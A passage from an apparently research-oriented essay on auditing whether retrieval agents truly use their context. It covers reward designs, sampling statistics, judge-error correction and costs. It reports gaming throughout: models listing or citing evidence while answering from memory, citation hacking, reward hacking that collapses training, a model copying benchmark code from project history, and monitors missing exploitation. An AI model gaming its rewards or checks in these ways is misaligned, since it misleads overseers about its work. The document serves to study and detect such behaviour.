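GPT-5.5, which played no part in the training, then labelled trajectories as driven by evidence or by prior knowledge. It labelled 41.9% of CIPO's trajectories as evidence-driven, compared with 29.9% for IGPO, an agent rewarded for progress towards the correct answer. Among correct answers, the shares were 70.2% and 59.4%. By this measure, about 30% of CIPO's correct answers still came mainly from memory, even though the training had rewarded dependence on context at every step.

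The judge's labels also have a limitation, because CIPO rewards writing that would be improbable without the search results, and such writing is likely to look evidence-driven to a reader. Guo and colleagues checked the supporting passages by hand but don't report doing the same for the judge's labels. A replacement test would give better evidence than these labels.

### Rewarding a useful collection of evidence

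In *MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026), the model edits a memory of evidence before it answers. It can add a passage, drop one, or link two and explain how they fit together. A separate model with fixed weights measures how surprising the correct answer is, given the question and the current memory. The memory's value is the proportion by which it reduces that surprise.

Suppose the surprise is 2.0 with an empty memory, 1.9 with either of two passages and 0.5 with both. The memory's value is then 0.05 with one passage and 0.75 with both. Adding the first passage earns little immediate reward, the problem Chen and colleagues identified. MAVEN therefore adds credit at the end for each passage, equal to the value the final memory would lose without it, here 0.70. Dropping a misleading passage also earns a reward if it makes the correct answer less surprising.

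On LongBench v2, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 38.8 after outcome-only training, 40.1 with an added reward for listing the right evidence, and 43.5 with MAVEN. Feedback on each edit seems to help more than a score for the finished list.

This reward measures whether the collected evidence would help *another* model predict the answer. The trained model might collect excellent evidence and still answer from memory. Gao and Marttinen leave broader human evaluation of faithfulness to future work. *CARE-3D* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions about three-dimensional scenes, acknowledges the same limit. Its reward compares the probability of the correct answer with and without the returned evidence. This comparison measures the evidence's support for the answer, not a particular sampled trajectory.

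### How a model can earn the reward without the reading

Each of these methods still trains the model to increase a score. Under LongRLVR, for example, a model that already knows that the answer is 30 days gets a reward of 1 for the answer and can double it by listing the right passages, even if it never uses them. This post-rationalization would receive the full reward.

Citation rewards have the same weakness. *DR Tulu* (2025), a method for training research agents, rewards a citation if it points to a real source and a language model judges that the source's text supports the claim. A claim recalled from memory would meet both conditions if it were paired with a well-chosen source.

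The rewards differ in how close they come to testing dependence:

| Reward | What it tests | How a model could earn it without using the evidence to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Use, citations | Form | Cite any passage that exists |
| LongRLVR | Match with a reference list | List the right passages, then answer from memory |
| *DR Tulu*; Proof-of-Use, early answer reward | Support | Find a source that agrees with a remembered answer |
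| MAVEN | Usefulness to another model | Collect good evidence, then answer from memory |
| Proof-of-Use, altered evidence | Dependence of the "helpful" verdict | Judge relevance correctly, then answer from memory |
| CIPO | Dependence of the next reasoning and query | Repeat retrieved details that don't affect the answer |

Search-G1's reward is tied most closely to the answer, since it uses a prediction of whether deleting the evidence would change the answer. But the model is rewarded based on that prediction, which can be wrong.

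Researchers have already encountered some of these problems. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes *citation hacking*, in which an agent cites every document it retrieved to make sure it includes the necessary ones. The paper's remedy is to penalize irrelevant citations.

*LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for quoting passages that a second model could predict much better with the document than without it. In one version, the reward was the absolute fall in surprise, and the model learned to quote long-winded or obscure text, which is surprising to begin with. An obscure sentence whose surprise falls from 6.0 to 1.5 gains 4.5, while a plain one that falls from 2.0 to 0.2 gains only 1.8. Rewarding the *proportional* fall reverses the order, because the obscure sentence's surprise falls by 75% and the plain one's by 90%. On LongBench v2, an 8-billion-parameter model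 scored 32.8 with no such reward, 32.4 with the absolute version and 36.2 with the proportional one. Even the proportional version might reward irrelevant quotations, because any exact quotation is easy to predict from the document that contains it.

Rewarding a model directly for depending on its context doesn't solve the problem, because its output can depend on the context in useless ways. An agent answering questions about a lease's notice period could begin every answer by copying out the lease's reference number, which depends entirely on the lease but has no bearing on the question.

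Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, encountered a similar problem when they rewarded a model for writing responses that were more probable with the full image than with much of it hidden, typically 60%. This difference has no upper limit, and they warn that a model may "hack" it until its performance collapses. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) explains how this can happen with a closely related measure. The model can shift towards outputs that are almost impossible under the comparison condition, which makes the difference grow without limit whether or not the reasoning is good.

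Wang and colleagues noticed that outputs became more random as training collapsed, so they added a penalty for randomness. With it, average accuracy rose from 47.9% to 49.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 58.8% to 61.7% for a 7-billion-parameter one. They also sorted the models' errors by hand and found 30.5% fewer errors caused by misreading the image. This is good evidence of a real improvement, partly because the hand-sorted errors were not part of the reward.

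### Checks kept out of training

Rewarding a sign of context use can make the sign less informative. Suppose an agent uses the lease in 60 of 100 runs and cites the notice clause in all 60. In the other 40 runs it answers from memory and cites the clause in only four. Of the 64 runs with a citation, 60 (94%) used the lease, so a citation is good evidence of use. Now suppose training rewards the citation, and the agent learns to add it every time. The citation rate rises from 64% to 100%, but the agent still uses the lease in only 60 runs. Training a model against a reader of its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative in the same way.

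An audit must therefore use checks that training didn't reward. VERITAS shows the difficulty of relying on rewarded checks, since the small judge that supplied its training reward also measured its improvement.

Zhao and colleagues took more care when they trained a model to base its answers on several independent sources. A small judge supplied the reward, but a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the results, because a grounding score "can be inflated as well as improved". They also separated out questions for which every supporting page traced back to one source. A truthful answer to such a question deserves at most level 3 on their seven-level scale, so a higher score means either that the judge erred or that the model has learned to present copies of one source as independent confirmation. An auditor can use such questions without knowing in advance how the model might cheat.

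A second judge is less useful if it relies on the same signs as the first. If training rewarded sentences that mention the lease, another language model will probably rate them highly too. Changing the clause to 45 days is a better check, because a model that still answers "30 days" fails it even if it mentions the lease. The auditor should also remeasure the check's error rates on the finished model. In Search-G1, readouts fitted only at the start of training lost most of their accuracy as the model changed.

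A developer could try to avoid these problems by rewarding the model for passing the replacement test. That would be a much better reward than a passage list, and a model that passed the test on new documents would be using its context by definition. The audit would still need documents and kinds of edit that weren't in training. For example, a model trained on edits to the correct clause might learn to repeat whichever number looks out of place. Changing the landlord's notice period instead would expose this.

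A held-out check can also influence training through the developers' choices. Suppose they audit 20 versions of an agent, with 200 runs each, and release the one with the highest rate of context use. Even if the true rate is 80% for all 20, the highest score will be about 85% on average, by luck. If the versions do differ, the choice will also favour any whose context use the check overestimates. The developers can remove the effect of luck by auditing the chosen version again on new runs, but they need a different check to find out whether the first one overestimated its context use.

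## How many trajectories to read and what it costs

Auditing 20 versions of an agent with 200 runs each means reading 4,000 trajectories. At ten minutes per trajectory, that would take about 670 hours. Far fewer trajectories may be enough, depending on whether the auditor wants to find one example of a shortcut, show that shortcuts are rare, or measure how common they are.

### When the sample contains no shortcuts

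Suppose an auditor reads 100 random trajectories and finds no shortcuts. The true rate could still be above zero. If a share *p* of all runs contain a shortcut, the probability that *n* random runs contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 100 clean trajectories the bound is 2.95%, so the true rate may still be about 3%. Statisticians call the approximation 3/*n* the *rule of three*.

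The same formula gives the number of trajectories to read to find a rare behaviour. If 1% of runs contain a shortcut, an auditor has to read 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

| Trajectories read | Upper bound if none has a shortcut | Chance of seeing a 1% behaviour at least once | Margin of error when the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 39% | ±11 points |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% | ±8 points |
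| 299 | 1.0% | 95% | ±4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Over 99.9% | ±2.5 points |

Measuring a common behaviour precisely takes a lot of reading, because halving the margin of error requires four times as many trajectories. The size of the collection hardly matters, so a random sample of 299 trajectories is about as informative for a collection of a million as for one of 10,000.

These figures assume that the reader recognises every shortcut. *AGORA* found none in 413 correct trajectories, which gives a bound of 0.7%. If its readers would have caught only 60% of shortcuts, the bound rises to 0.7%/0.6, or 1.2%. An auditor can estimate this catch rate by mixing in trajectories with known shortcuts without telling the reader which they are.

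The 0.7% bound applies to the correct runs that the same two models would produce on similar questions under the same conditions. It doesn't cover other models or agents with internet access. The researchers read all 413 of the two models' correct runs, so if they missed nothing, the rate among those runs is exactly zero. The 0.7% is for both models combined. Gemini-3.1-Pro's 215 clean runs give a bound of 1.4% on their own, and GPT-5.5's 198 give 1.5%.

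### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

An LLM judge can label so many trajectories that the luck of the draw hardly matters, but its own mistakes still do. Suppose a judge flags 12% of runs as shortcuts. Its sensitivity is 0.90, so it catches 90% of real shortcuts, and its specificity is 0.92, so it wrongly flags 8% of innocent runs. If *p* is the true rate, then

share flagged = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

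Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.04/0.82 = 4.9%

The true rate is therefore less than half the share that the judge flagged. About 49 of every 1,000 runs would contain a shortcut, and the judge would flag 44 of them. It would also flag 76 of the 951 runs without one, so only 37% of its flags would be correct.

This correction is very sensitive to the specificity. If the specificity were 0.94 instead of 0.92, the true rate would be 7.1%, and if it were 0.88, it would be zero. An auditor who estimated the specificity from 160 innocent runs would know it only to within about four percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 9%. Having the judge label another million trajectories wouldn't narrow that range. Measuring the specificity to within one point would take about 2,800 innocent runs with human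 labels.

There is a cheaper way to use people's time, which is to have them read a random sample of the flagged runs and another of the unflagged ones. Suppose they read 200 of each and find 74 real shortcuts among the flagged runs (37%) and one among the unflagged (0.5%). The judge flagged 12% of all runs, so the estimated rate is

0.12 × 0.37 + 0.88 × 0.005 = 4.9%

This estimate doesn't depend on how the judge performed on earlier runs. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged runs. One shortcut in 200 of them is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.8%, which would raise the overall estimate by two points.

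Kapoor and colleagues had people check only flagged runs, because confirming a flag in a long transcript is much easier than finding something the judge missed. On CORE-Bench, people agreed with all 31 flags they checked for one behaviour. Up to 9% of that judge's flags could still be wrong, by the formula for clean samples.

### Several runs of the same question

The calculations so far assume that trajectories are independent, but evaluators often run each question several times, and runs of the same question tend to resemble one another. For example, a model asked about a lease's notice period can answer from memory in every run if the period is the usual 30 days, but recall will probably fail every time if the period is unusual.

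Statisticians measure this resemblance with the *intraclass correlation*, *ρ*. It is 0 if two runs of the same question are no more alike than runs of different questions, and 1 if all runs of a question have the same label. With *m* runs per question, the sample is worth

effective sample size = number of trajectories / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose an auditor reads eight runs of each of 100 questions and *ρ* is 0.5. The divisor is 4.5, so the 800 trajectories count as about 178 independent ones. If none of the 800 contained a shortcut, the upper bound would be roughly 1.7%, compared with 0.4% if they were all independent.

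| Runs read per question | Trajectories read | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 133 |
| 4 | 400 | 160 |
| 8 | 800 | 178 |

Reading 800 trajectories instead of 400 adds the equivalent of only 18 independent trajectories. No number of runs of these 100 questions would be equivalent to more than 200 independent trajectories. An auditor with time for 800 trajectories should therefore read one run of each of 800 questions, if there are that many. Reading a second run of some questions is still useful because it lets the auditor estimate *ρ*.

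The *AGORA* result also needs this adjustment. All eight models failed the same 56 of its 362 questions, so the 413 correct runs come from at most 306 questions, and the two models must have solved at least 107 questions in common. If they always took the same route on those shared questions, the effective sample size would be the number of different questions solved. That could be as few as 215, which would double the bound to 1.4%.

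### Which trajectories to draw

A random sample is the simplest way to estimate a rate, but a slow way to collect examples of a particular failure. In *ARCHER*, Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve mathematics problems with a calculator. They used an unfiltered random sample to estimate how common each type of error was. To study the errors themselves, they drew a separate *stratified* sample, dividing the runs into groups by whether the answer was correct, whether the problem needed the calculator, and how long the reasoning was, and then sampling from each group.

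One of their trained models got 14% of its answers wrong. In 4.9% of all its trajectories, the first error came after the calculator had returned a correct result. Some of these may be failures to use context, since the calculator's output is part of the context. To find 30 such trajectories, an auditor would have to read about 610 chosen at random, but only about 86 if they read only those with wrong answers.

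In an audit of context use, the most informative runs are usually those with correct answers to questions the model can also answer closed-book, because recall could have replaced reading. Suppose a lease-reading agent has 1,000 correct runs, 300 of which it could have answered without the lease. The auditor reads 150 of those 300 and finds shortcuts in 45 (30%), then reads 50 of the other 700 and finds a shortcut in one (2%).

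Simply adding the two groups together would give 46 shortcuts in 200 trajectories, or 23%. This is far too high, because the auditor deliberately read more of the suspicious runs. Weighting each group by its true size gives the right estimate:

0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 2% = 10.4%

The margin of error is about ±3.5 points, compared with ±4.2 for a simple random sample of 200. The auditor also gets 45 examples of shortcuts to study from the first group, while a simple random sample would contain about 21 in total.

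Dixit and colleagues gave each trajectory one main label, for the earliest error that caused the rest, and added a second label where it helped. This rule is useful here too, because without it the same run might count as two or three failures. For example, if an agent opens the wrong lease and then misquotes its notice period, the main label should be the wrong lease.

#### Letting differences between models guide the reading

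Stratifying only works if the auditor already knows what to look for. Hodoscope, an open-source tool, helps people find unfamiliar behaviour. A language model summarises each of the agent's actions, leaving out details such as file names. The software then places similar summaries close together on a map and highlights areas where one model's actions appear much more often than those of other models. People can click on actions in these areas to read the trajectories around them.

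On Commit0, a benchmark that asks agents to rewrite code removed from real software, the map showed a cluster of commands specific to MiniMax M2.5. Reading them showed that the model was finding the original code in the project's history and copying it back. Its score fell significantly after the benchmark's maintainers closed this loophole.

This comparison wouldn't reveal a shortcut that every model takes equally often. It may also miss recall from memory, because recall can leave no action to plot on the map, although an auditor comparing whole trajectories might notice a missing search.

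### Finding when a behaviour began

Developers who audit a model during training also have to choose which *checkpoints*, or saved versions, to sample from. Checking only the final version can show that the model takes shortcuts but not when it started taking them. Reading a large sample from every checkpoint would take too long.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested ways of finding the training step at which a model starts to exploit its reward. They trained a small model with an LLM judge that gave extra credit for a known irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit this in six of eight settings. Detectors then tried to identify the step from the training logs, without seeing the source of the extra credit. An auditor could search for a drop in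 context use in the same way, although reward hacking is a different problem from ignoring documents.

The most accurate detector was an AI agent that chose what to read. It typically sampled from across the training run, picked out a suspicious pattern, found two checkpoints between which the pattern became common, and read more closely between them. This method is called *bracket-and-shrink*. Across the six runs, the agent's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. In one illustrative trace, it identified the exact step, 91, when the model began ending its answers with phrases such as "feel free".

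In another trace, an agent built on a different model compared little more than the first and last checkpoints and concluded that the behaviour began at step 631, the end of training. It had begun around step 116. The agent correctly noticed the exploitation but mistook the point where it was obvious for the point where it started.

For leases, suppose a training run saves 65 checkpoints, numbered 0 to 64, and the auditor reads 50 trajectories from each one chosen. Reading checkpoints 0, 16, 32, 48 and 64 might show that context use fell between 16 and 32. The auditor then keeps halving that interval, starting with checkpoint 24, and needs only four more checkpoints to find the two neighbours between which the drop occurred. The total is 450 trajectories, compared with 3,250 for reading 50 from every checkpoint.

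This works well if context use falls once, by a large amount. Samples of 50 would easily reveal a fall from 90% to 50%, but might miss one from 90% to 80%. If context use fell and then recovered between two of the first five checkpoints, the auditor would not see the change.

Wang and colleagues also tested two simple monitors that read three outputs from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. Both missed the exploitation in three of the six runs, including the one with "feel free". The researchers attribute the misses to the monitors judging each checkpoint in isolation. A friendly closing line looks harmless unless the reader knows that earlier answers didn't have one, so reading more outputs this way might not have helped much. An auditor should compare early trajectories with late ones, ideally without knowing which are which.

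The researchers did this when they tested whether people could agree on how visible the exploitation was. From each of four runs, they took ten outputs each from before, around and after the estimated starting point. They shuffled the 120 outputs, and five of the researchers labelled every one without seeing the training step. All five agreed on 85 outputs, and at least three agreed on every output. In 34 of the other 35, the labels differed by one point on a three-point scale.

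That took 600 labels. When agreement is this high, an auditor could use the same time to read 500 different trajectories and have a second person label 100 of them. This would give a much more precise estimate of the rate and still test whether readers apply the labels the same way.

### What audits cost

Running the agents is often the largest expense. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 per run, and logged 2.5 billion tokens. Testing one agent cost an average of $13 on the cheapest benchmark and more than $450 on the most expensive. They also lost about $1,000 on τ-Bench runs spoiled by leaked test examples. Reading a few trajectories from the first batch might have saved most of that $1,000.

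Their $40,000 doesn't include the cost of the audit, but that can be roughly estimated from their other figures. The average run used about 115,000 tokens. Their judge, GPT-5, cost $1.25 per million input tokens in September 2025, so reading one average run would have cost about 14 cents. Reading the 2,184 audited runs once would have cost about $310, and reading all 21,730 about $3,100. These estimates exclude the judge's output, and checking six behaviours separately would cost about six times as much. The cost may also have been lower, because logs of agents' model calls often repeat earlier text and the trajectories may have been shorter than the token counts suggest.

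People are much slower. At 250 words per minute, a person would need nearly six hours to read 115,000 tokens (about 86,000 words). Skipping repeated text would shorten this considerably, and many search agents write far less. In *MemoReason*, checkers averaged about ten minutes per question. At that pace, one person would need about 50 hours to read 299 trajectories.

Very long trajectories can make an audit expensive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and used about $400,000 in free API credits.

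If all the credits had gone towards the transcripts, they would have come to about $300 per transcript. Even working ten hours a day for all six days, the three investigators would have had only about eight minutes per transcript. Reading a two-million-token transcript would take about 100 hours. AI agents therefore did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which people then had to make sense of.

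At the other extreme, the detectors that Wang and colleagues tested cost between a fraction of a cent and $1.56 per training run:

| Work | Amount of material | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running agents (Kapoor and colleagues) | 21,730 runs | About $40,000 |
| Simple monitor (Wang and colleagues) | 48 outputs from one training run | About $0.003 |
| Agent using bracket-and-shrink (Wang and colleagues) | One training run | About $0.05 |
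| Claude Code with an Opus model (Wang and colleagues) | One training run | $1.56 |
| Investigation of an incident (METR) | About 1,300 very long transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | About $400,000 in API credits, plus three investigators |

On this task, how a detector searched the logs mattered more than how much it cost. The five-cent agent cost about 16 times as much as the simple monitors but missed none of the six cases. Claude Code with Opus cost more than 30 times as much as the five-cent agent, and its estimates of the starting point were off by an average of 46 steps, compared with the agent's 20.

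An experiment can be cheaper than either kind of reading. Khan and Bhuyan ran their planting probe on free-tier hardware, which a cloud provider lets people use without charge. Testing whether an agent follows an edited lease requires one more run, which would cost $1.84 at the average price in Kapoor and colleagues' study. Preparing the edit may cost more than running it, because someone has to check that the new notice period doesn't contradict the rest of the lease. For a single changed number, the experiment could still be quicker than spending ten minutes reading a trajectory and then labeling it "can't tell".

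### Sampling or reading everything

As judges become cheaper, developers can try to cover everything instead of sampling. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. But monitors can cover every run without examining every trajectory closely. The simple monitors in Wang and colleagues' experiment covered all six training runs, but read only 48 outputs from each and missed half of the cases.

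Full coverage is most useful for rare and serious behaviour. Suppose that an agent opens a file of reference answers in 100 of a million runs. A random sample of 299 runs has a 3% chance of including any of those 100. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 that reads all million runs would flag about 90 of them.

With a specificity of 0.92, though, the same judge would also wrongly flag about 80,000 runs, and checking those at ten minutes each would take more than 13,000 hours. Raising the specificity to 0.999 would cut the false alarms to about 1,000 and the checking time to about 170 hours. To detect whether the model opened a file, a program that searches the tool log could probably do even better.

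Reading every run helps much less with estimating how often an agent uses its context. Labelling a million runs removes nearly all the sampling error, but the specificity is known only to within four points, so the shortcut rate in the earlier example could still be anywhere from zero to 9%. A careful person who read 400 random runs and found shortcuts in 20 would estimate the rate at 5%, give or take about two points.
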